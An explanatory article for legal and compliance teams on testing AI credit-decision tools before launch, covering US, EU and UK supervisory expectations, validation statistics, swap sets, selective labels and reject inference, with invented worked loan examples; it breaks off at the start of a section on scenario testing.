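# What legal and compliance teams can learn from testing AI decision tools before launch

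## What is tested before launch, who tests it and what supervisors expect

A decision tool is a computer system that an organisation uses to decide, or to help its staff decide, how to treat a person. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, insurers to set premiums, employers to choose whom to interview, and public bodies to select benefit claims to check. Most contain a model, which is software that turns data about a person into a score or prediction. In many newer tools, the model is a form of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning that a computer derived its formula from past cases.

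Before a tool goes live, the organisation's staff test it, and the people who built it usually run most of the tests. In-house lawyers and compliance staff (who check that the organisation obeys the law and its own rules) then have to approve, restrict or oppose the launch, often based on results that somebody else produced. Consumer credit has the oldest and best documented practice of this kind. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models as early as 1997.

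### One loan application, step by step

A hypothetical applicant asks a bank for a $15,000 car loan. The bank's tool first gathers the application form, the applicant's file at a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's borrowing) and perhaps a year of current-account transactions. This data can be wrong for mundane reasons. The bureau may have merged the files of two people with the same name, the applicant may have entered a monthly income in the box for annual income, or the software may have filled an empty field with a zero, which the model treats as "no debts".

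The model then estimates the chance that this applicant will fall 90 days behind on payments within 24 months, for example 8%. If the developers trained the model on the wrong cases, or on a period when hardly anyone defaulted, that estimate is wrong and so is everything based on it. The bank converts the probability into a score, where higher means safer, and 8% becomes 640. This conversion is a separate calculation, so if the team replaces the model but forgets to replace the old conversion table, the score will be wrong even if the probability is correct.

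The next item is the cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. Managers choose it by weighing how much they want to lend against the losses they will accept. An applicant who scores between 620 and 660 would pass with a cut-off of 620 but not with one of 660. The usual statistics on how well a model ranks borrowers are the same in both cases, so they give a reader no information about the cut-off.

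The bank also applies policy rules, which are fixed conditions checked before or after the model runs, such as a minimum age, a minimum income or no bankruptcy in the past three years. A rule that counts only wages as income turns away pensioners with excellent scores. Because a score of 640 is close to the cut-off of 620, the tool passes the file to an underwriter, an employee who judges loan applications. The value of this review depends on what the underwriter can see and how much time they have. An underwriter who sees only a score and a green light two hundred times a day will probably agree with the tool nearly every time.

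The software then records the decision and sends it out. Errors can occur here too, for instance if the system treats a lost connection to the credit bureau as a refusal. When a bank refuses an application, US law requires it to give the applicant the main reasons in an adverse action notice. The tool supplies them as reason codes derived from the model. Suppose the income rule caused the refusal, but the software looks for reasons only in the model. The applicant then gets a letter that wrongly gives too many recent credit enquiries as the reason, and the bank has probably broken the law even though the model worked correctly.

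An application passes through eight steps: data, model, score, cut-off, policy rules, human review, decision and reason code. A test of the model covers only one of them. If the model is flawless and each of the other seven steps handles 99% of applications correctly, with independent errors, then about 93% of applications (0.99⁷) are processed without error, and roughly 7 in every 100 are affected by at least one. These figures are invented, and real errors tend to cluster, but small error rates do add up over this many steps. Several of the steps that matter most to a lawyer, such as the policy rules, the human review and the stated reasons, are outside the model.

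Tools in other fields have similar parts. An employer's screening tool scores CVs, shortlists those above a threshold, applies a rule about the right to work and sends the list to a recruiter. An insurer's tool produces a price, and a benefit agency's tool produces a list of claims to investigate.

### Who does the testing

Large banks usually divide the work among three groups. The first consists of the developers who build the tool and the business managers who use it and earn money with it. The second group, which includes risk managers, validators and the compliance function, checks the first. In validation, people who can judge a model objectively check that it works as intended and that the bank knows the model's limits. The third group, internal audit, checks the quality of the second group's work. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026),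 issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, and they generally do not repeat development or validation.

The three agencies accept that developers test their own models, if possible together with future users. Validators then judge the quality and extent of the evidence from these tests. The agencies acknowledge a conflict of interest because development and validation groups may have different incentives, but they do not insist on a separate validation department. In their view, the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the organisation is structured.

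The guidance's section on roles does not mention lawyers or compliance staff, perhaps because the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. Under that definition, an unlawful refusal counts mainly for the money it may cost the bank. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance issues in scoring models. A bank that wants its compliance staff to question models therefore has to write that role into its own policies.

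Compliance staff can become involved when the business first proposes a tool, when developers choose the tests and pass marks, or when the results go to an approval committee. If they join at the committee stage, they can only accept or reject tests that others designed. The OCC's more recent material for its examiners points towards early involvement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider involving compliance staff from design and procurement through to the system's retirement, with authority to approve at meaningful points.

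### How organisations grade tools by risk

Organisations grade their tools before testing them and spend most of their testing time on those with the top grades. A tool's grade therefore largely determines how much evidence compliance staff will later see.

Under the joint guidance, a bank weighs a model's inherent risk against its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions it makes and the weakness of its data. Materiality combines exposure, meaning how much business depends on the output (the size of a loan portfolio, for example), with purpose. Models that serve regulatory requirements or manage the bank's financial risks generally count as riskier. A bank may limit its oversight of a model it deems immaterial to identifying it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. These criteria measure risk to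 the bank, so a car-loan model ranks high. A model that sorts the bank's own job applicants could come out as immaterial because no loan portfolio depends on it, although its mistakes deny people jobs.

In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, announced a framework for examining how banks use AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". The law firm Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), lists the seven factors in the framework's grading method: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (where the system comes from). On explainability, examiners ask whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that would support a legally required adverse action notice,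 according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

The factors lead to four tiers, shortened here from Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026):

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own; hard to reverse; high impact | Real-time credit decisions; payment agents; release of fraud holds |
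| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a human monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a human must approve; reversible | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action | Internal productivity tools |

Credit appears in three of the four tiers, depending largely on the human's role in the decision. A bank can therefore move a tool down a tier by adding a reviewer, which gives it a motive to overstate what the reviewer does. The OCC seems to have anticipated this. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system does, and merely clicking to approve may not count as oversight.

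The EU's AI Act classifies AI tools by use, and its high-risk uses include creditworthiness assessment, recruitment, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a reviewer does not by itself change a tool's classification. Those guidelines were not yet final in November 2026. The Act exempts some tools that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never tools that profile people, and a credit score that draws on someone's personal data is hard to describe as anything other than profiling.

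### What US supervisors expect of conventional models

The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance had shaped model testing at large American banks since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and other agencies replaced it with joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Effective challenge remains its central idea. The agencies define this as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and bring about appropriate changes, from development to monitoring. These people need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made. Someone can easily have two of these and lack the third. A general counsel may be independent and powerful but unable to follow a validation report. A skilled junior validator may find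 the flaw but be unable to delay the launch.

Validation has three parts. To check conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the model's design and assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. When theory is little help, as with many machine-learning models, they may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as products, clients and markets change. A bank can complete only the conceptual soundness check before launch. At that stage, it can run outcomes analysis only on past cases and can only plan the monitoring.

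According to the agencies, validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use". They allow an exception for circumstances such as an urgent business need. A bank that uses the exception should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and set controls such as closer monitoring or limits on use (for example, a staged release). The agencies do not define urgency or set a deadline for finishing the validation. Compliance staff who encounter this exception would do well to ask for a written definition and deadline.

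The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers. A bank may never receive the supplier's code or data, but the agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to validate the model.

SR 26-2 gives compliance staff little leverage, though, because it contains no enforceable standards. The agencies write that departing from it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although violations of law and unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management still can. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell counts this disclaimer among the main changes from the 2011 text, along with a narrower definition of "model". The new definition leaves out simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It therefore excludes the minimum-income rule in the car-loan example,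 and arguably also the code that picks the reasons for the refusal letter. Within these limits, the bank decides what is material, how rigorous a test should be, who is independent enough to validate and what level of performance is acceptable.

The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. They described both as novel and rapidly evolving, left banks to find suitable controls through their general risk management, and announced a request for information on the subject.

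### What the OCC added in November

The framework of 4 November partly fills that gap. The OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is "more applicable" to the rest. A conventional scoring model that decides car loans in seconds therefore belongs mainly under SR 26-2, even though the November framework puts real-time credit decisions in its top tier. If the bank adds an AI agent that reads payslips and passes the figures to the scoring model, both documents are relevant to the tool.

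The framework differs most from established practice on when to validate. Steptoe interprets it to mean that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary between runs, or if its behaviour changes with model updates, new prompts (the instructions that staff or software give the system) or modifications by a supplier. The National Law Review article gives the same interpretation and adds that the OCC encourages tests for invented facts, hostile inputs and different answers to similar prompts. On this reading, compliance approval covers only the version the testers saw, so somebody has to decide before launch which changes will require retesting.

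Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that the framework's language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. A second article in the National Law Review notes that the tiers have no mandatory scoring formula or fixed controls, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

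Compliance staff also cannot easily invoke the threat of an examiner's formal criticism, which US supervisors call a "matter requiring attention". Under OCC and FDIC standards in force since 2 November 2026, an examiner can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring stress that a possible future violation is not enough by itself, and a tool that has not launched can have only future violations. An objection on legal grounds therefore has to rest on the law itself. The OCC acknowledges that fair-lending and consumer-protection duties bind the bank whatever technology it uses.

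### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union has chosen binding duties but postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set 2 December 2027 as the date from which the high-risk duties apply to credit scoring and the other listed uses. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A tool already in service on that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Tools for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A bank that launches a credit tool in November 2027 therefore does not have to meet the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the tool's design.

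Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider, while one that buys a model is a deployer, which has fewer duties and a right to instructions from the seller.

Providers must test a high-risk system before it reaches the market or goes into service. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, they must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A team therefore cannot meet the requirement by choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. This gives compliance staff a good reason to join early, before the pass marks are set. The Act does not specify any numbers, so the provider must decide and defend whether a credit model should identify 60% or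 80% of future defaulters, and how far its errors may differ between groups.

The amended articles, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has compiled in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contain further duties that bear on a launch:

- The provider must draw up technical documentation before launch, keep it up to date and hold it for ten years.
- Instructions for use must state the accuracy that testers found and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They must also cover performance for particular groups of people, but only "when appropriate".
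- The design must allow the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The degree of oversight should match the risk, the autonomy of the system and its context.
- Providers need a quality management system. Banks largely meet this duty through the governance rules of financial services law, but not its parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting of serious incidents.

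A lender that buys a system and then alters it substantially can become the provider itself. The 2026 amendments specify that the original supplier must then give the lender technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. For legal teams, the supplier's terms are worth checking for this clause before anyone customises a bought-in model.

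### The UK's principles for banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Its five principles cover the identification and grading of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures that limit the harm when a model underperforms. Banks grade their own models by materiality and complexity, and they name a senior manager who is responsible for the overall framework. SS1/23 goes further than the American SR 26-2 in one respect, because the PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex decision rules that are not models but have a material bearing on business decisions. A bank would therefore at least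 have to consider controls for a complicated set of lending rules that SR 26-2 does not cover. Each bank judges which rules are complex or material enough.

### Three separate questions

Whichever regime applies, the people who sign off a launch are answering three questions that call for different evidence.

Validators and testers can largely establish before launch whether the tool works as designed, if they test all eight steps. They can check that the model ranks past borrowers well, that the conversion table belongs to the current model and that the letter gives the true reason for a refusal.

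Lawyers must judge whether the tool is lawful, and they need the testers' figures to do so. A tool can do exactly what its designers wanted and be unlawful for that reason. The wages-only income rule is one example. Another is a neutral cut-off that shuts out a legally protected group without sufficient justification, which American lawyers call disparate impact.

The hardest question to answer is what will happen when people use the tool. That depends on who applies next year, whether underwriters read the files or approve them unread, and what happens to jobs and interest rates. Nobody has observed any of this on launch day, so staff have to work with forecasts and evidence from similar tools. A validation under SR 26-2 mainly answers the question about design. If compliance staff receive a launch paper whose only conclusion is "fit for use", they should ask who has looked at the other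 two questions, and on what evidence.

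## Testing on past applicants whose outcomes are known

Most of the figures in a launch paper come from old cases. The bank takes loans it made some years ago, runs the new model on them as if the borrowers had just applied, and compares the scores with what they went on to do. The test is cheap and harms nobody. But it covers only people the bank lent to, which limits what it can establish about a tool the bank will use to lend to others.

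### How the test works

Developers start by defining a bad outcome, which in the car-loan example is falling 90 days behind within 24 months. Banks define it differently, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the agency's examiner manual whose text dates from March 2007. The definition also need not match the one a bank uses for writing off loans. The definition is worth checking because a bank that counts only write-offs will report a lower default rate than one that counts 90-day arrears, even if their borrowers are identical.

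The developers then collect past loans, with each applicant's data as it stood on the day of the application. Mistakes in this step tend to make a model look better than it is. If the file contains a credit bureau record from after the default, the model can infer the default from its consequences.

For a holdout test, the developers split the loans at random, for example 70% for training and 30% for testing. They fit the model to the training loans only, then score the others and compare the results. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but the test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the team tries forty versions of the model and keeps the one with the best holdout result, part of that result is luck, so staff can reasonably ask how often the developers checked the holdout results. According to the FDIC, a development sample normally contains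 at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 refused applicants, and often many more.

A random split puts loans from the same months in both the training and test sets. In an out-of-time test, developers train the model on loans from, say, 2022 and test it on loans from 2023. This is closer to real use, since a tool always decides on people who apply after its training data ends. A model that does well on the random split but clearly worse on the later year has learned patterns that did not last. The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies list both tests among those that developers may run. A bank that has run only the random split has therefore not departed from the guidance, and compliance staff may have to ask for the out-of-time test.

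When a bank tests a vendor's model, it can keep control of the test by withholding the outcomes from the vendor. *Selling a Credit Score*, a chapter of an online book, describes the usual procedure. The bank freezes a file of past applications, the vendor scores them without seeing the outcomes, and the bank compares the scores with the outcomes.

### Ranking and level of risk

Suppose a bank tests a model on 10,000 past borrowers, sorted by score into five groups of 2,000. The figures are invented.

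| Borrowers by score | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 200 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| Second fifth | 100 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Middle fifth | 60 (3%) | 120 (6%) |
| Fourth fifth | 30 (1.5%) | 60 (3%) |
| Highest fifth | 10 (0.5%) | 20 (1%) |
| All | 400 (4%) | 800 (8%) |

The model ranks these people well, since each group defaulted less often than the one below it. Launch papers usually report this using one of two statistics.

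The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a lower score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Here it is about 0.74. Some papers instead give the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC, minus one.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (K-S) measures how well a score separates borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid, at the cutoff where the separation is greatest. The two lowest fifths contain 600 of the 800 defaulters, or 75%, but 3,400 of the 9,200 people who repaid, or 37%. The difference of 38 percentage points is the largest at any boundary in the table, so the K-S is 38.

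The same model greatly underestimated how many people would default, predicting 400 defaults when there were 800. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 5% of the people it assigns a 5% risk will default. In this example, 10% did. Neither the AUC nor the K-S measures this error, because both depend only on the order of the scores. Doubling every prediction in the table would make the calibration perfect without changing either statistic.

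Glennon (2006) warned in slides for an OCC workshop that a model developers choose for its ability to tell high risks from low ones may be poor at predicting how likely default is. This problem is common with generic scores from outside suppliers. The order of risk usually carries over from one bank to another, but the level of risk at a given score often changes. The FDIC gives the example of a credit bureau's chart that shows 1 bad account in 20 at a certain score, while the bank using it has 5 in 20.

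Staff who receive only an AUC or a K-S should therefore ask for a table like the one above. It should show each score band separately, since a model can be right on average while understating the risk of its weakest borrowers and overstating that of its strongest. Lawyers can take the same position as FDIC examiners, who are told that they generally do not need to know the details of the statistical tests but should expect management to be able to explain them.

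### Simulating a cut-off

The level of risk matters because managers use it to set the cut-off. They try different cut-offs on past cases and count how many people the tool would approve at each one and how many of those people defaulted.

If a repaid loan earns the bank $600 and a default costs it $6,000, lending is profitable as long as fewer than about 9% of borrowers default. The second fifth in the table has a predicted default rate of 5%, so a manager who trusts the model sets the cut-off below that group and expects to earn $540,000 from it (1,900 × $600, minus 100 × $6,000). But 200 of the borrowers actually default, so the bank loses $120,000. Those borrowers also have damaged credit records, from loans the bank would not have wanted to make had it known the true rate.

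A good simulation includes the policy rules as well as the model. If the team leaves out the minimum-income rule, it will forecast too many approvals. Approval rates are easier to forecast than defaults, because the bank can run every past application through the new tool, including those it refused, but can count defaults only among people who got a loan.

### Who would get a different decision

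When a new tool replaces an old one, the most useful result for a compliance reader is often the swap set, the group of people whom the two tools would treat differently. Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) defines swap-ins as customers whom the lender did not approve under the old model but would approve under the new one, and swap-outs as the reverse. Suppose a bank runs last period's 12,000 applications through both tools:

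| | New tool approves | New tool refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old tool approved** | 5,000 (outcomes known) | 600 (outcomes known: 72 defaulted) |
| **Old tool refused** | 1,000 (outcomes unknown) | 5,400 (outcomes unknown) |

Approvals rise by 400, from 5,600 to 6,000, and a business summary would probably report only that increase. But 1,600 people get a different decision, and 600 of them lose access to credit. Of those 600, 528 repaid their loans. Compliance staff can check whether many of them are pensioners or self-employed, for example, or live in the same few districts. A later section covers the additional methods needed to compare legally protected groups. Staff can also read a few dozen of the files, which is often the quickest way to find a rule or data field that produces strange results.

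Net figures hide this movement in published material too. FICO's *Scoring Innovation Means More Consumer Home Loans*, a marketing paper by the company that sells the most widely known US credit score, compares two versions of that score at a cut-off of 680. Under the newer version, 3.9% of borrowers move above the cut-off and 2.4% fall below it, and the paper emphasises the net gain of 1.5%. FICO concludes that more consumers would be approved, but its percentages cover only mortgages that lenders had already granted and exclude applicants they had turned away.

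The American mortgage industry faces the same limit on a larger scale. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, are moving to newer credit scores. In MBA's *Joint Trade Letter to FHFA on Historical Data Publication* (2024), trade groups asked for the swap-ins and swap-outs that the new scores would produce in the companies' automated underwriting, or at least the swap-outs. The two companies have since published large historical files for testing the scores, but these leave out applicants who never got a mortgage. The files cover loans the companies acquired between about April 2013 and September 2025, according to Fannie Mae's *Historical Credit Score Files Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

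### The outcomes that nobody observed

The main flaw in testing on past cases concerns the lower left cell of the swap table. The new tool approves 6,000 people, including the 1,000 in that cell, whom the old tool would have refused. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of the 6,000, or 300 people, will default. The validators check the prediction against past borrowers, find that 5% of those with the same scores defaulted, and pass the model. But the old tool had approved those borrowers, so their default rate may not hold for the 1,000 it would have refused.

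After launch, the 5,000 applicants whom both tools approve default at the predicted 5%, which makes 250 defaults. The 1,000 newcomers default at 15%, adding 150. The total of 400 is a third more than forecast. Under the earlier profit assumptions, the bank loses $390,000 on the newcomers instead of earning the expected $270,000. No test on past borrowers would have revealed this, however large the sample, because none of them belonged to the group that caused the loss.

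This can happen when the old process used information that the new model does not have. For example, underwriters may have refused applicants whose payslips looked altered without recording the reason. The refused applicants then have the same recorded income and credit history as people who got loans and repaid them, so the model gives both the same score. It can also happen when the old policy excluded a whole type of applicant, because the model then has to extrapolate from people unlike them.

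Past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. It occurs whenever a decision prevents the outcome from happening. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved on release. Likewise, an employer never learns how well rejected candidates would have done the job.

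Lenders rarely know how much more often refused applicants would have defaulted than approved ones, because they seldom approve people at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online lender that randomly approved 1,967 small loans in Spain. Of the loans Monedo approved in the normal way, 39% went bad, meaning at least three months of missed payments, compared with 66% of the randomly approved loans. The random sample includes people Monedo would have accepted anyway, so the rate among those it would have refused must have been higher than 66%. These are very risky loans, and a bank that refuses few applicants would probably find a much smaller difference.

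The missing cases can also distort a comparison between two tools. The old tool has already screened out the applicants it scored lowest, so a test on the remaining borrowers doesn't measure how well it spotted them. FICO argues that this has happened in the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac data, where its older score can be measured only from 620 upwards, and that the effect lowers the score's measured strength by 15% or more. FICO has an obvious interest in this argument, because the comparison favours its competitor VantageScore. The mechanism is real, though, and the same distortion is worth checking for when a launch paper compares a new tool with its predecessor on borrowers the predecessor approved.

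### Estimating how refused applicants would have behaved

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and adding them to the training data. The FDIC describes it as a normal part of building a credit scoring model. Each method relies on an assumption about people whose behaviour nobody has seen. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with ten approaches and tested them on the randomly approved loans, whose outcomes were known. The table shows six of these approaches. The last column is the share of bad loans among those the model would approve, averaged over approval rates between 20% and 40%.

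| Treatment of refused applicants | What it assumes | AUC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Approved borrowers are a good enough guide | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all of them as bad | The old policy never refused anyone who would have repaid | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by the model's own prediction (hard cut-off) | A model trained on approved borrowers is also right about refused ones | 0.803 | 24.6% |
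| Label them in proportion to an assumed default rate for each score range (parcelling) | The analyst can judge how much riskier refused applicants are | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Give more weight to borrowers who resemble the whole pool of applicants (reweighting) | The recorded data explain the old decisions | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only selected refusals, in several rounds (bias-aware self-learning) | Outcomes can be inferred for refusals that are not too unlike past borrowers | 0.817 | 22.1% |

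The gains are modest. The best method, which the researchers developed themselves, reduces bad loans by 1.8 percentage points, and the crudest does considerable damage. It matters more to compliance staff that an inferred outcome is an assumption. If the developers label refused applicants with the model's predictions and then count those labels as test results, they are testing the model against its own predictions. A launch paper should state how many of the outcomes behind each figure were observed and how many were inferred.

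### Correcting the test instead of the model

Kozodoi and colleagues found that correcting the evaluation brought larger gains. In their procedure, called Bayesian evaluation, the tester assigns each refused applicant a probability of default, for instance from the score the lender used at the time. A computer then draws an outcome for each of them at random, so that someone with a 30% probability defaults in about 30% of the draws. It calculates the AUC, or another measure the tester chooses, on approved and refused applicants together. The computer repeats both steps many times, until the average result stabilizes.

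On the Monedo data, estimates of the AUC from approved borrowers alone had a root-mean-square error of 0.123. Bayesian evaluation reduced this to 0.011. It also reduced the error in the estimated rate of bad loans among approved applicants from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Reweighting the test cases, a more established correction, did not improve the AUC estimate, which had an error of 0.128. The researchers estimate that choosing the approval rate with their evaluation method would add about $29 of profit per loan, compared with $3 from the better-trained model, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the money on each default.

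These are large improvements, but they come from one lender in an unusually risky market, and the people who designed the method also tested it. The method did less well in a simulation in the same study. Testing on approved borrowers alone led to a forecast of 1.4% bad loans when the true figure was 21%, and Bayesian evaluation removed only about half of the error.

The method also depends on the probabilities the tester enters. In the worked example, if the old score gave the 1,000 newcomers a 12% risk, the corrected forecast would be 370 defaults, which is much closer to 400. If underwriters had refused them because of suspicious payslips, the old score might also give them 5%, and the forecast would stay at 300. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated decisions like these, in which staff overruled the score for reasons outside the data. Their estimates became less accurate but were still better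 than estimates based only on approved borrowers.

The bank also needs to have kept the data of applicants it refused, which raises privacy questions that the legal team will have to settle before anyone can run the test.

### Reporting a range

Some statisticians prefer to give a range when past decision-makers relied on unrecorded information, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range in such cases. It gives a single figure only if the recorded data explain who was selected and every kind of applicant had some real chance of selection. Lending often fails the second condition because a lender that enforces a minimum credit score approves nobody below it.

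*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) bounds the possible results by setting an explicit limit on how much hidden cases may differ from approved borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. The method therefore still needs some approved borrowers of every kind. The limit applies to the odds of default, meaning defaults divided by repayments. The paper uses it to bound a model's largest errors, but it also works for a count of defaults. A 5% default rate is odds of 1 to 19. If the odds among the 1,000 newcomers may be up to twice as high or half as high, their default rate lies between 2.6% and 9.5%, and the forecast for all 6,000 becomes 276 to 345 defaults. If the odds may differ by a factor of up to four, the upper end rises to 424, and the range includes the 400 defaults that actually occurred.

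The data cannot show whether two or four is the right limit, so somebody has to choose one and give reasons. Lawyers and compliance staff can join that discussion without knowing any statistics, because they know, or can find out, why the bank used to refuse these people. A business case that holds at 300 defaults but fails at 345 is fragile, and a committee that sees only the figure of 300 cannot tell that it is.

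### Finding out what happens to refused applicants

Better evidence requires finding outcomes for at least some of the applicants whose outcomes are missing. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) discusses several sources of this data in the context of American discrimination law.

The easiest source of outcomes for refused applicants is the credit bureau. Many of them have other debts, and their files show whether they kept up the payments. This works best for mortgages, because most refused applicants have some other kind of loan. But default rates vary by product. Credit card holders typically default more often than people with car loans, so a bank cannot apply one product's rate to another without adjusting it. Repayment on the same type of loan from a competitor is a closer match. However, the people who found another lender may be better risks than those who did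 not, which would make the refused group look safer than it is.

The most reliable method is to approve a random sample of applicants who would otherwise be refused and wait to see whether they repay. Caro and colleagues write that many lenders already do some testing like this, and they suggest that regulators could require small trials as part of fair-lending examinations. To protect the borrowers, regulators could bar lenders from reporting defaults on these loans to credit bureaus or pursuing the debts. The FDIC manual is more sceptical. It justifies reject inference by arguing that lending to people a bank would otherwise refuse, only to improve a model, would be too expensive and potentially detrimental.

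Whether the trial is too expensive depends on what the bank would do otherwise. In the worked example, a trial with 300 of the 1,000 newcomers would produce about 45 defaults and cost the bank $117,000 after counting the profit on the loans that are repaid. Approving all 1,000 without a trial would cost $390,000. The harm to borrowers is harder to justify, since the bank would be lending to people it suspects cannot repay. Lawyers would have to check the trial against any rules on affordability, and should insist on protections like those Caro and colleagues propose. It makes sense to draw the sample from people the new tool would approve, because the launch decision depends on them and not on the 5,400 both tools refuse.

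A bank that cannot follow up every case can choose the informative ones. Mansouri took loans with known repayments and hid some of the outcomes. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how much each could reduce the uncertainty, removed a median of 61% of it, while recovering the same share at random removed 16%. This method works for outcomes that are recorded somewhere, such as in a bureau file, but not for loans that no lender ever made.

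### How old the evidence is at launch

Even complete data would be out of date. A loan has a known outcome only once its outcome window has passed, which in the car-loan example takes 24 months. That is also the period over which FICO scores predict serious delinquency, according to the FDIC. If the bank then needs six months to build and validate the model, a launch on 1 January 2027 looks like this:

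| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| Bank makes the loans used for training | July 2022 to June 2023 |
| Bank makes the loans used for the out-of-time test | July 2023 to June 2024 |
| Outcome window of the newest loan ends | June 2026 |
| Team builds and validates the model | July to December 2026 |
| Launch | 1 January 2027 |

The newest loan with a known outcome is two and a half years old at launch. The newest loan in the training data is three and a half years old, because the out-of-time test uses the most recent year of loans. To make up for this, some teams retrain the model on all the loans after testing. They then launch a version they haven't tested, so compliance staff should ask whether anyone has compared it with the tested one.

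The FDIC says scorecards could be considered "antiquated when they are put into production". Some are much older than the timeline above implies. VantageScore built its VantageScore 4.0 credit score on 45 million consumer files from 2014 to 2016 and released it in April 2017, according to its *Implementing a New Credit Score in Lender Strategies*. Fannie Mae began accepting the score from a limited group of lenders in April 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *HUD, FHFA roll out plans for new credit scoring in mortgages* (2026). All approved lenders have been able to use it since 9 September, according to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*. By then its development data was about ten years old.

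A score trained on old data can still be useful, and testers can check it against newer loans. The historical files for VantageScore 4.0 include applications up to about June 2025, but the most recent borrowers had made payments for only about a year when Fannie Mae published the files on 1 July 2026.

A bank can get fresher evidence by shortening the window. With 12 months of repayments instead of 24, the newest loan would be 18 months old at launch, but the test would miss everyone who defaults in the second year. Alternatively, the bank can keep the 24-month window for the main test and add an early check on newer loans. If 2% of borrowers from early 2024 missed a payment within their first six months, compared with 4% of those from early 2026, the default forecast is probably too low, and the committee can learn this before launch instead of two years later.

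## Testing with common scenarios and invented applications

In a scenario test, staff write or select applications, run them through the tool and compare each result with the one they expected. They do not have to rely on past loans or wait 24 months for repayments, because they are checking how the tool handles an application, not whether the borrower pays. The test can cover all eight steps, from data to reason code, if staff enter the applications where real applicants do and follow them through to the letter.

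### Building a scenario set

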